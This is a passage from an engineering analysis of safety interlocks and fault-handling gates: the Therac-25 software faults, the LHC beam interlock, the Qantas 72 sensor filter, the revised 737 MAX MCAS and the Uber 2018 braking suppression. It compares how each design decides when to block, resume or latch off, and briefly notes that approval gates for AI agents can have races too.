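1. While the machine waited for the setup to finish, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a variable called Class3. Any value other than zero meant that the turntable's position needed checking.
2. A second task, running at the same time, read Class3. If the value was not zero, it called a routine named Chkcol, which raised a fault flag if the turntable was in the wrong position. If the value was zero, it skipped Chkcol.
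3. Set-Up Test read the fault flag. If the flag was up, the routine scheduled another pass. If the flag was down, the treatment could go ahead.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0, and the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes. The software did not set the flag, and the machine switched on its full 25 MeV beam with the turntable in the field-light position.

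The scheduler started its tasks every 0.1 seconds. If each pass took one such cycle, the check was missing for 0.1 seconds in every 25.6, so a command sent at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of arriving while it was missing.

As a claim about the flag, the guarantee held throughout this accident, since the software never allowed the beam while the flag was up. It failed as a claim about the world because a lowered flag could mean either that the check had found nothing wrong or that it had not run. The design also let Set-Up Test, the routine waiting to proceed, write the variable that determined whether the gate checked anything. Wan and colleagues' theorem excludes this kind of influence, which occurred here through a counter overflow without any malicious engine.

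### An edit within eight seconds

The two accidents at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, in March and April 1986, had a different cause. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription required "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about 8 seconds.

The keyboard routine stored the chosen mode and energy in two bytes of shared memory. One task read the first byte and positioned the turntable. Another read the second byte and adjusted the beam, including several bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. The software was supposed to check for edits during this time and start again if it found one. But it checked only while a particular flag was set, and a delay routine that ran several times during the magnet adjustment cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The beam task therefore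 missed any later edit, while the turntable task acted on it. This left the beam with X-ray settings and the turntable in position for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two.

A second flaw made this worse. The variable that marked data entry as complete recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line, and it did not change if the cursor moved away again. Programmers call such faults races, because the result depends on which of two concurrent activities finishes first. (Software that pauses AI agents for approval can have races too.)

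In the two accidents at Tyler, the Therac-25 stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", but both patients died. The dose monitor had saturated, so it displayed only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. In the first accident, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. Later simulations estimated the overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area about a centimetre across.

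After a pause, the operator could resume treatment with one key, up to five times, without re-entering any data. The operator therefore decided whether to treat the anomaly as resolved, but had almost no evidence to go on. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and on the day of the first accident the room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken. Stops were also routine. According to *Medical Devices*, a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

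### Repairs, tests and a machine that only blew fuses

AECL first told hospitals to deal with the editing fault by removing the cap of the "cursor up" key and taping its switch open. Its programmers then moved the instruction that cleared the flag to the end of the magnet routine and added a variable that recorded whether the cursor had left the command line. To fix the Yakima fault, they had the code set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding 1.

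These changes addressed the faults investigators had found. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not confident that they had found them all, and concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. The final plan of July 1987 therefore added a hardware interlock on the turntable and an independent circuit to stop the beam after a single abnormal pulse. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. After any dose-related stop, the operator now had to re-enter all the settings.

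Testing had missed both faults because each appeared only when an operator did something within a narrow interval. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that this meant hours of use. Two engineers spent a day on the Tyler machine after the first accident and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it after the second accident, with the operator's help and some practice at typing fast enough. The Yakima fault had a 1 in 256 chance of appearing each time a tester performed the right sequence, so the tester would have to repeat the sequence about 177 times to have an even chance of seeing it.

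The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using the machine. Leveson and Turner report that he traced the trips to unusual editing sequences that triggered the bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. This is the best evidence in the case for an independent gate. It comes close to a controlled experiment because both machines had the same programming error, but only the Therac-20 had separate hardware to block the beam.

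The Therac-25's software check shared a processor, memory and scheduler with the program it guarded, so an error in the program could disable the check. It failed two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor: the system did not always invoke it, and ordinary code could change the variables it depended on. The turntable had position switches, but software read them. AECL blamed one of these switches for a 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company claimed that its modifications improved safety by five orders of magnitude. An FDA official later thought that the Yakima fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

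### A permission that has to be present

At its design energy, each of the LHC's two beams stores 360 megajoules, about as much energy as 80 kg of explosives (Wenninger, 2016, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*). If something goes wrong, the fallback is what CERN calls a beam dump, in which fast magnets kick the beam out of the ring and into a carbon block 10 metres long.

The gate is the Beam Interlock System. Each connected subsystem sends it a permit, a signal that says the subsystem is ready for beam. If $p_j$ is 1 while subsystem $j$ gives its permit and 0 otherwise, the overall permit is

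$$P = p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_n$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The beam may circulate only while $P = 1$, so a single missing permit is enough to dump it. Wenninger counts 189 inputs. They cover some 4,000 monitors that detect particles escaping from the beam, as well as magnet currents, vacuum valves, access doors and buttons in the control room. Controllers around the ring combine the inputs nearby and pass on the result.

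According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), optical fibres carry a permit signal of about 10 MHz around the ring, and the beam may continue only while the signal is present. A controller that loses one of its inputs interrupts the signal, and the dump system treats the missing signal as a request to dump the beam. A broken fibre has the same effect. A controller that stops working at the LHC also removes the permit, whereas a check that did not run in the Therac-25 left the beam enabled.

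This protects against a sensor that stops sending a signal, but not against one that is stuck at a healthy reading and so keeps its permit up. CERN therefore varies the high voltage of the beam loss monitors to find dead channels. It runs this test at least once every 24 hours, or after the next dump if a fill lasts longer.

The interlock combines yes-or-no signals and does not diagnose what is wrong, which keeps it small enough to analyse thoroughly, as Anderson required. It does contain code. *The CERN Beam Interlock System* (Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, 2010) describes two redundant logic chips, with code written by different engineers from the same specification. Unlike the Therac-25's software, these chips have one job and share nothing with the programs that operate the accelerator. Monitoring functions, such as the event log, are also separate from the two safety channels.

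CERN also uses ordinary software, but only to supplement the hardware. Ponce, Wenninger and colleagues describe a software interlock that has run since 2008. It can compare data from many systems and, by Wenninger's count, runs over 5,000 tests, but it takes seconds to react. It can request a beam dump or block injection, and the hardware can still dump the beam without it. An error in this software may cause a needless dump or miss a slow problem, but it cannot keep the beam in the ring when a hardware permit is missing.

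### Fail-safe and fault-tolerant design

A fault-tolerant system keeps working after a component fails, while a fail-safe system stops the hazardous operation when it can no longer guarantee protection. The LHC's interlock uses both approaches. It has spare power supplies, so the failure of one does not interrupt the beam, but a broken permit loop triggers a beam dump.

Redundancy can serve either purpose, depending on how the channels are combined. Suppose that a channel fails to pass on a real dump request with a small probability $p$ and requests a needless dump with a small probability $q$. If channels fail independently, the approximate probabilities are:

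| Arrangement | Missed dump | Needless dump | With $p = q = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | $p$ | $q$ | 0.001 and 0.001 |
| Two channels, either can dump | $p^2$ | $2q$ | 0.000001 and 0.002 |
| Three channels, two must agree | $3p^2$ | $3q^2$ | 0.000003 and 0.000003 |

The LHC's permit loops follow the second arrangement, with two loops per beam. This makes a missed dump very unlikely but doubles the number of needless dumps, which is a good tradeoff when the only loss from a dump is time.

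The weak point is the assumption that the two logic chips fail independently. In the original design they share a circuit board, so one fault could affect both. *Design Considerations for CERN's Second-Generation Beam Interlock System* (Romera, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version that puts them on separate boards for this reason. CERN planned to install it from 2026, and *Reliability analysis of the new beam Interlock system for CERN's accelerator complex* (2025) describes it as keeping the proven architecture.

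Puccio and colleagues use component failure rates to estimate a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for a false dump and 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a missed one, or one false dump in about 1,100 hours and one missed dump in about 35,000 years. The missed-dump figure is about as small as AECL's 4 in a billion for the wrong mode, so a small number is not much evidence by itself. CERN's figure at least comes from an analysis of the whole interlock design, though that analysis would not reveal a mistake in the common specification.

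It also depends on repairs. If one of two channels fails, the other can still dump the beam, so the failure can go unnoticed. After every emergency dump, automatic checks therefore test whether both channels responded. Wenninger adds that the dump system has its own checks, and that if these fail, operation stops until an expert has investigated. CERN also blocks new beam until software has analysed the recorded data and the operators have signed the result. If the analysis finds a critical problem, only a protection expert can release the block. Restarting therefore requires new evidence and a person's decision, whereas the Therac-25 needed only a keystroke to resume.

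### Three turns of the ring

The LHC has to respond quickly because a fault can make the beam dangerous within a few turns of the ring. A controller reacts in about 20 microseconds, and the request reaches the dump system in less than about 100, according to Sakharov. The dump magnets then wait for a 3-microsecond gap in the beam, because they need that long to reach full strength. Removing the beam takes one more turn, or 89 microseconds. Going from request to empty ring can take about three turns, or 270 microseconds.

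Some faults happen too fast for any gate to react. If a dump magnet fires outside the gap, it deflects part of the beam only halfway and sweeps it across the equipment downstream. CERN therefore keeps absorbers permanently in place to catch these particles. Wenninger gives an estimate of about one such spontaneous firing a year, though none had occurred during high-intensity running by the time of writing.

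Injection has a similar problem, since a full-strength beam could hit something on its first turn. CERN therefore allows only a weak probe beam into an empty ring, and allows a stronger one only while some beam is already circulating. The circulating probe is direct, recent evidence that the path is clear.

The dump system can fail too, so it is one of the subsystems that must give a permit. A monitor compares its magnet settings with the beam's energy and requests a dump if they begin to diverge, while the system can still carry one out. Calcoen, Gabourin and Siemko describe a second link from the interlock to the dump magnets in *CERN Beam Interlock Redundant Dump Trigger Module Performance During LHC Run 2*. If the unit that waits for the gap fails, this link triggers a dump without waiting. Some of the beam may then hit the absorbers, but that is better than leaving the beam in the ring.

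### Rules for ignoring an input

Operators cannot always satisfy every input while setting up the machine. For instance, they need a circulating beam to align the collimators, the blocks that catch stray particles. CERN therefore lets them mask some inputs, which means leaving them out of the calculation of $P$. The alternative was to loosen many thresholds temporarily, but then someone would have had to restore each one correctly.

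Operators can mask about half the inputs, and only while the beam is too weak to damage copper. According to *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016), the interlock ignores the masks if the measured intensity exceeds the limit. Operators therefore don't have to remember to remove them. In the Therac-25, the Class3 variable was in effect an accidental mask that worked even at full beam power.

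CERN based the limit on an experiment that fired protons at a stack of metals. At 450 GeV, the energy at which beams enter the LHC, copper suffered damage from about 2 × 10¹² protons. The limit at this energy was at first 10¹² and later 5 × 10¹¹, because the beams turned out narrower than expected. A more energetic beam does more damage per proton and is also more concentrated, so the limit falls as the energy $E$ rises:

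$$N_{\max}(E) = 5 \times 10^{11} \left(\frac{450\ \text{GeV}}{E}\right)^{1.7}$$

At 4,000 GeV this gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ protons, or a ninth of one ordinary bunch. That was too strict in practice, because systematic errors in the position monitors made it necessary to set up the machine with ordinary bunches. CERN therefore accepted a smaller safety margin in return for better measurements, and introduced a relaxed limit that allowed two or three ordinary bunches, roughly 20 times as many protons.

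Masking also makes many inputs depend on the same measurements. An error in measuring the beam's energy or intensity could keep several inputs masked at once, which Sakharov identifies as a common input failure. CERN's energy measurement has fourfold redundancy for a similar reason.

### The collider's record

In 2012 the protection systems ended about two-thirds of the LHC's high-intensity fills, and operators ended the rest. About 14% of all beam dumps above injection energy were false, meaning that failures in the protection systems themselves caused them. Radiation disturbing the magnet protection electronics caused 65% of these false dumps, and the beam interlock caused only 1.5%.

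*Operational Performance of the Machine Protection Systems of the Large Hadron Collider* (Zerlauth, Antoine and colleagues, 2019) covers 2015 to 2018, when each beam stored up to 300 megajoules. It lists 1,596 beam dumps during stable collisions. Operators had planned 655 of them, equipment monitoring triggered 685, and beam monitoring triggered 57. Another 151 were tests, and 48 (3%) were false. The beam damaged no equipment in those four years.

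The same review lists 3,706 dumps when injection, acceleration and commissioning are included. Even if all of them worked, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 1,200 per dump. Experience alone cannot confirm a target such as Romera and colleagues' limit of one undetected failure in 1,000 years, so any claim to meet it has to rest on component analysis and regular tests.

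Records from neighbouring systems support the same conclusion. *Reliability Analysis of the LHC Beam Dumping System* (Filippini, Carlier and colleagues) reports that internal faults of the dump system between 2009 and 2013 led to safe removal of the beam. *PICv2 and BISv2* (Uythoven, 2021) reports that the interlock protecting the magnet circuits had no recorded interlocking failure from 2007 to 2021.

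The beam dump system still had unexpected problems. In 2017 operators injected beam into the gap that the dump magnets need. In July 2018 an electrical flashover reduced the system's ability to spread the beam over the dump block by almost half during the last part of the sweep. Neither event damaged the accelerator, but both weakened the fallback, and the permit logic is based on the assumption that the fallback works.

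### How far the collider's success carries over

Both accelerators had a safe state available, so that does not explain the difference between them. The Therac-25's was simpler, since switching off its beam only interrupted a treatment. Organisation probably explains part of the difference. CERN had a working group on machine protection from 2000, eight years before the first beam, and raised the stored energy in steps with reviews in between. AECL had one programmer and poor records. Comparing the Therac-25 with the Therac-20 gives better evidence for separate hardware, because the two machines shared much of their software.

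Almost anything that goes wrong with the collider's beam eventually sends particles into the surrounding equipment, where monitors can detect them. Engineers did not foresee that grains of dust would fall into the beam, yet the monitors caught the resulting losses. *Dust-induced beam losses in the Large Hadron Collider* (2024) counts more than a hundred premature beam dumps from this cause, and more than ten cases in which a bending magnet lost its superconductivity. A kitchen robot has no comparable quantity to measure, because a spill, a burn and a crushed finger have little in common physically. Even at CERN, Zerlauth and colleagues consider special runs and experiments a major concern because they take the machine outside its validated settings, and a robot in an open environment operates outside its own validated settings much of the time.

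The permit logic also did not cover every hazard in the tunnel. On 19 September 2008, with no beam in the ring, a defective joint between two magnets started an electric arc. It released about 600 megajoules of magnetic energy and damaged some 700 metres of the accelerator, and 53 magnets needed repair or replacement. The helium release exceeded the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. A gate protects only against hazards that its fallback can remove, and dumping the beam would have made no difference here.

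Some of the design carries over to almost any machine. The gate can have its own processor and memory, treat a missing signal as a refusal, and limit masks to conditions in which a failure would do little harm. Stopping whenever one input drops out is harder to transfer. If each of 189 inputs wrongly withdrew its permit once in ten years, the machine would stop unnecessarily about 19 times a year. The LHC lost beam time to 48 false dumps during stable collisions in four years, but an aircraft that shut off its flight controls that often would crash.

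Such a machine needs fault tolerance, for example three sensors of which two must agree. This reduces both needless and missed interventions, as long as the sensors fail independently. But the machine has to keep acting on some reading, so its software must also determine which reading to reject, what to use instead, and when to use the rejected sensor again.

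## An airliner whose filter readmitted bad data after 1.2 seconds

On 7 October 2008, software for rejecting faulty sensor readings failed on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. One of the aircraft's three air-data units was sending intermittent false readings, and the flight control computers twice pitched the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured.

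*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces both pitch-downs to the filter that was supposed to keep such readings out. The filter blocked readings on their way into the decision engine, rather than commands on their way out as the LHC's interlock does. It had the same purpose because a high enough reading on this aircraft moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose.

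### Two minutes of false readings

The important readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's computers therefore push the nose down when it is too high, and the pilot's control stick has no effect on pitch while they do.

At 04:40:26 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending wrong data. Five seconds later a fault indication appeared for its inertial data, such as pitch and roll, but the unit kept labelling most of its air data as valid. At 04:40:34 the flight recorder logged the first false angle of attack, 50.6° when the true value was about 2°. The unit's processor probably produced many of the false values by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. The investigators never established what triggered this.

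At 04:42:27 the aircraft pitched down to 8.4° below level, which threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond and lost 690 feet before it recovered. A second, milder pitch-down followed at 04:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 05:32.

### How the filter worked

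Each flight control computer read the three angle-of-attack values, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, every 40 milliseconds. For most other quantities, the computers used the median of the three units, which a single wrong unit cannot change much. They could not do this for the angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both sensors on the right could give the same wrong value, which would then be the median.

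The computers therefore used the average of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and protected it as follows:

1. They compared $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ with the median of all three values. A deviation counted as suspect if it exceeded a preset threshold $\theta$:

$$|\alpha_i - \operatorname{median}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3)| > \theta \quad \text{for } i = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

2. If neither value was suspect, they used the average, with a limit on how fast it could change.
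3. If either value was suspect, they ignored both and used the last valid result for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ as it stood, without comparing it with the median or limiting the change. They then went back to normal operation. A spike that was already present at that moment did not start another hold.

A separate check ran at the same time. If any unit deviated from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected it for the rest of the flight.

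Together these rules handled nearly every fault. A sensor that stuck at a wrong value or drifted was excluded after one second, 0.2 seconds before the hold ended, and the computers then averaged the other two. A single short spike was over before the hold ended. Extra spikes during the hold had no effect because the computers were not using the readings. The rules missed only one case, in which a spike shorter than a second was followed by another that was present when the hold ended.

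### The second spike

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in an engineering simulation. The times below are measured from the start of the first spike, and sensor 2 reads 2.3° throughout.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Value the computers used | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Normal operation |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3°, held | The deviation starts the hold |
| Before 1.0 s | 2.3° | 2.3°, held | The spike ends too soon for the computers to reject the unit |
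| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 26° | The hold ends during a second spike |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 26° | The elevators move to push the nose down |
| After about 1.6 s | 2.3° | Falling steadily from 26° | The spike has ended, but the limit on change slows the return |
| About 3.0 s | 2.3° | Below the trigger level | The pilot regains control of pitch |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. It triggered two protections at once, one against stalling and one against a tendency to pitch up at high speed. They moved the elevators by 4° and 6°, which add up to the 10° on the flight recorder. The limit on the rate of change should have slowed the jump to 26°, but step 4 bypassed it. It made things worse because it only slowed the return to the correct value.

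Each computer also checked its own output by calculating the elevator position separately in two channels. The channels sampled the sensors at slightly different times, so they disagreed during the pitch-down, and another computer took over the elevators. That computer ran the same filter on the same data, so the cause remained. After the second pitch-down, accumulated faults forced the system into a backup mode without the stall protection. The investigators concluded that this left little potential for further pitch-downs as severe as the first.

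### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

According to Airbus, 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could use an old angle-of-attack value during dynamic manoeuvres. The limit was therefore based on how long a remembered value stays usable, which is unrelated to how long a sensor stays faulty. Once the remembered value was too old, the software took a new one from the sensor that had just failed the comparison.

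The general fault in the design is that a timer closed the anomaly without evidence that the sensor had recovered. The filter worked as specified, holding the old value for as long as its own record showed a problem. That record cleared after 1.2 seconds, while unit 1 was still faulty.

The designers could have let the remembered value expire without trusting sensor 1 again. Sensor 3 was working, and the computers could already average sensors 2 and 3, as they did after rejecting unit 1. Repeating the comparison at the end of the hold would also have exposed the second spike. The ATSB mentions other features that could have helped, such as limits on the range of each input or a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. It also notes that every added feature brings complexity and may introduce new errors, so designers need a reason to include it.

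The inertial half of unit 1 had been showing a fault for almost two minutes when the nose first dropped. The filter did not use this evidence against the unit, and the crew had no instruction to switch off the air-data half as well.

### Why reviews and tests missed the gap

Airbus added the hold to fix an earlier problem. It first gave the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, the smaller A320's filter, which had no hold. On a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of an A340 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this, and the redesign introduced the 1.2-second gap.

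The safety assessment listed this result, a pitch-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew", as a possible effect of a falsely high angle of attack. The only cause it listed was two units sending wrong values at the same time, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

That conclusion fitted what Airbus knew. False spikes occurred on many flights, but only a very small number on any one flight. The air-data unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes in its failure analysis, so there was no reason to include them in an assessment that started from known equipment failures.

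Testing also missed the flaw. The tests of the new filter covered the problem that had prompted the redesign and checked that nothing else had broken. The ATSB considers it unrealistic to expect a test with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless somebody already suspected a problem there. The regulator was not much of a safeguard either, because certifying authorities did not generally examine this kind of change closely.

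The investigators think designers could probably have found the gap by working through all types of input in each of the filter's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. Almost 20 years later, they could not determine how much of this Airbus had done. They also doubt that the automated safety analysis tools of 2011 would have found the gap, because those tools started from known equipment failures. A tool that lets the three inputs take any values at any time would not have that limitation, and the filter seems small enough to search this way.

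### One event in 28 million flight hours

From 1992 to 2009, A330 and A340 aircraft flew over 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which false data from one unit caused a pitch-down. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The investigators classed the effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", partly because the protections had little or no effect near the ground. European guidance allowed hazardous effects at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the ATSB judged the record acceptable.

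A single event is weak evidence about whether the failure rate met the limit. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the limit. Airbus had also set itself a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, at which 28 million hours would produce about 0.03 events on average.

The long record is also mostly due to how rarely the air-data units failed in this way. Investigators know of three cases in over 128 million hours of operation. In the first, in September 2006, spurious stall warnings continued for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. The second was flight 72. In the third, in December 2008, the crew switched off the air-data half of the faulty unit after 28 seconds. So the filter faced a prolonged series of spikes on only two flights, and it failed on one of them, although it blocked almost all the spikes on that flight.

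### What Airbus changed

The crew in December 2008 acted so quickly because Airbus had issued a new procedure eight days after the accident. If a unit's inertial half showed a fault, which the filter did not take into account, pilots had to switch off its air-data half too.

Airbus then replaced the filter. According to the ATSB (2011) safety issue record, the new version still averages sensors 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. It makes additional comparisons between the three sensors and monitors each one for oscillation. If it detects a problem, it rejects the unit for the rest of the flight. The new filter can treat a series of short spikes as one fault, whereas the old one-second rule could not detect the series because each spike ended before the second was up. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

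### A rule that latches: the revised 737 MAX

A closing rule latches if the flag, once up, stays up until a set point, such as the end of the flight. Boeing adopted a latching rule for the 737 MAX after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor had activated MCAS, a function that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

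Pilots could interrupt the original MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset it. If the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This could happen repeatedly, with each command adding to the last.

FAA (2020), the review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the new design. The software compares the two sensors once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a specified time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. It also disables Speed Trim, a related function that adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes. A warning light stays on, and the system records a fault for maintenance staff.

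Boeing had to set the threshold above the normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. For disagreements below 5.5°, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. If one sensor jumps from 3° to 8° while the other stays at 3°, the result is still 3°.

The latch does not apply when the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor's circuit. MCAS then continues to operate with the other sensor. The software can identify the failed sensor in this case, which it cannot do when the sensors merely disagree, but MCAS again depends on one sensor. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one occurred, a limit on MCAS would restrict the effect to a single command of at most 2.5° of stabilizer movement.

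The same software also keeps MCAS from acting again until the measured angle of attack has fallen far enough below the activation threshold. This works well after a real steep turn. But a sensor that alternates between high and normal readings could let MCAS act repeatedly, so Boeing added a limit on total stabilizer movement. MCAS also latches off if it reaches that limit.

### What each closing rule costs

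| Closing rule | Example | Function lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The old A330 filter | Fresh readings for 1.2 seconds | The fault may still be there when time runs out |
| Fresh evidence | MCAS acting again after the angle has fallen | The function, until the evidence arrives | A faulty sensor can produce the evidence by chance |
| Latch | MCAS after the sensors disagree | The function, for the rest of the flight | A false alarm costs as much as a real fault |

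How much good data a latch blocks depends heavily on false alarms. If harmless disturbances trip a comparison once every 100 hours and flights last eight hours, a 1.2-second timer would block about a tenth of a second of fresh data per flight on average, while a latch would block about 19 minutes, or 4% of the flying time. Designers can reduce this loss by raising the threshold or requiring the disagreement to last longer, but then brief faults may never trip the latch, as happened with the spikes on the A330 in 2008.

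Latching does much less harm when there is a third sensor. An A330 that rejects one sensor still has two readings, but the 737 MAX has only two sensors, so it loses MCAS. Boeing could accept this because MCAS matters mainly near a stall or in tight turns, which are rare in airline flying. The A330's computers need an angle of attack throughout the flight, so they could not stop using all the sensors at the first disagreement.

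For a machine that has to keep working, the best rule seems to be to stop using the suspect sensor immediately, switch to independent readings, and take the sensor back only after it has agreed with them for some time. That time should depend on how the sensor fails. If spikes can be ten seconds apart, two seconds of agreement are weak evidence that the sensor has recovered. Even a long period of agreement cannot rule out a fault that leaves no trace between episodes. Wan and colleagues proved this limit for any gate whose data look the same in both conditions.

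A latch that lasts for one flight postpones the decision about whether to trust the unit again until the aircraft is on the ground. After the 2006 incident, maintenance staff realigned the faulty air-data unit and ran a system test, which found no further problems. The unit went back into service on the same aircraft and was unit 1 on flight 72 two years later.

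## Self-driving cars: braking withheld, a car that moved after a collision, a fleet that stood still

The A330 could not stop in mid-air, so its filter always had to supply some reading. Self-driving cars can stop, and they commonly do so as a fallback. The industry calls the intended end state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that this name overstates the safety, because the standard behind it describes only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops and what is beside or underneath it. An Uber car in 2018 should have braked and a Cruise car in 2023 should have stayed where it was, but Waymo's cars blocked the way when they stood still in 2025.

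### Uber: a second without hard braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running driving software that Uber was still developing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat of the car, an XC90, to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the software's response from the car's records.

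The software limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and did the following:

1. It suppressed braking for one second. In that time it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, or the operator took control. It gave the operator no alert.
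2. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

This gate withheld a drastic command until the system had confirmed the reason for it. Uber told investigators that it had added the suppression because false alarms would have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The concern was legitimate, because if false emergencies are a hundred times as common as real ones, about 99% of a car's emergency stops are unnecessary, and each one risks a collision from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car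 from behind. The figures don't show that needless braking caused any of these crashes, but such braking could clearly cause more.

The third step is harder to defend because the car applied the strongest permitted braking if it could only just avoid a collision, but slowed gently if the situation was slightly more urgent.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

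| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
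| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met such pedestrians. Such frequent changes in classification are good evidence that the software has not identified an object, but it was not designed to treat them as a warning.

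At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the suppression began. It ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software sounded the alert and started its plan for a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### How much the suppressed second cost

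The car travelled almost 19 metres during the suppression, but braking at once might not have saved the woman. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had to brake fully no later than about two seconds before impact to stop short of her. The software did not recognise the emergency until 0.8 seconds after that point, mainly because it had kept discarding its tracking history of her.

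If the brakes had responded immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, with the woman in the same place, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Under the old limit on jerk (how quickly braking can increase), full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber introduced after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The jerk limit therefore mattered at least as much as the one-second hold.

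Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better still. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its standard system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors in the simulation. Uber had disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake module could not rank competing commands. Like AECL with the Therac-25, Uber had removed an independent layer of protection without fully replacing it.

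The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, after Uber had already removed other safety layers.

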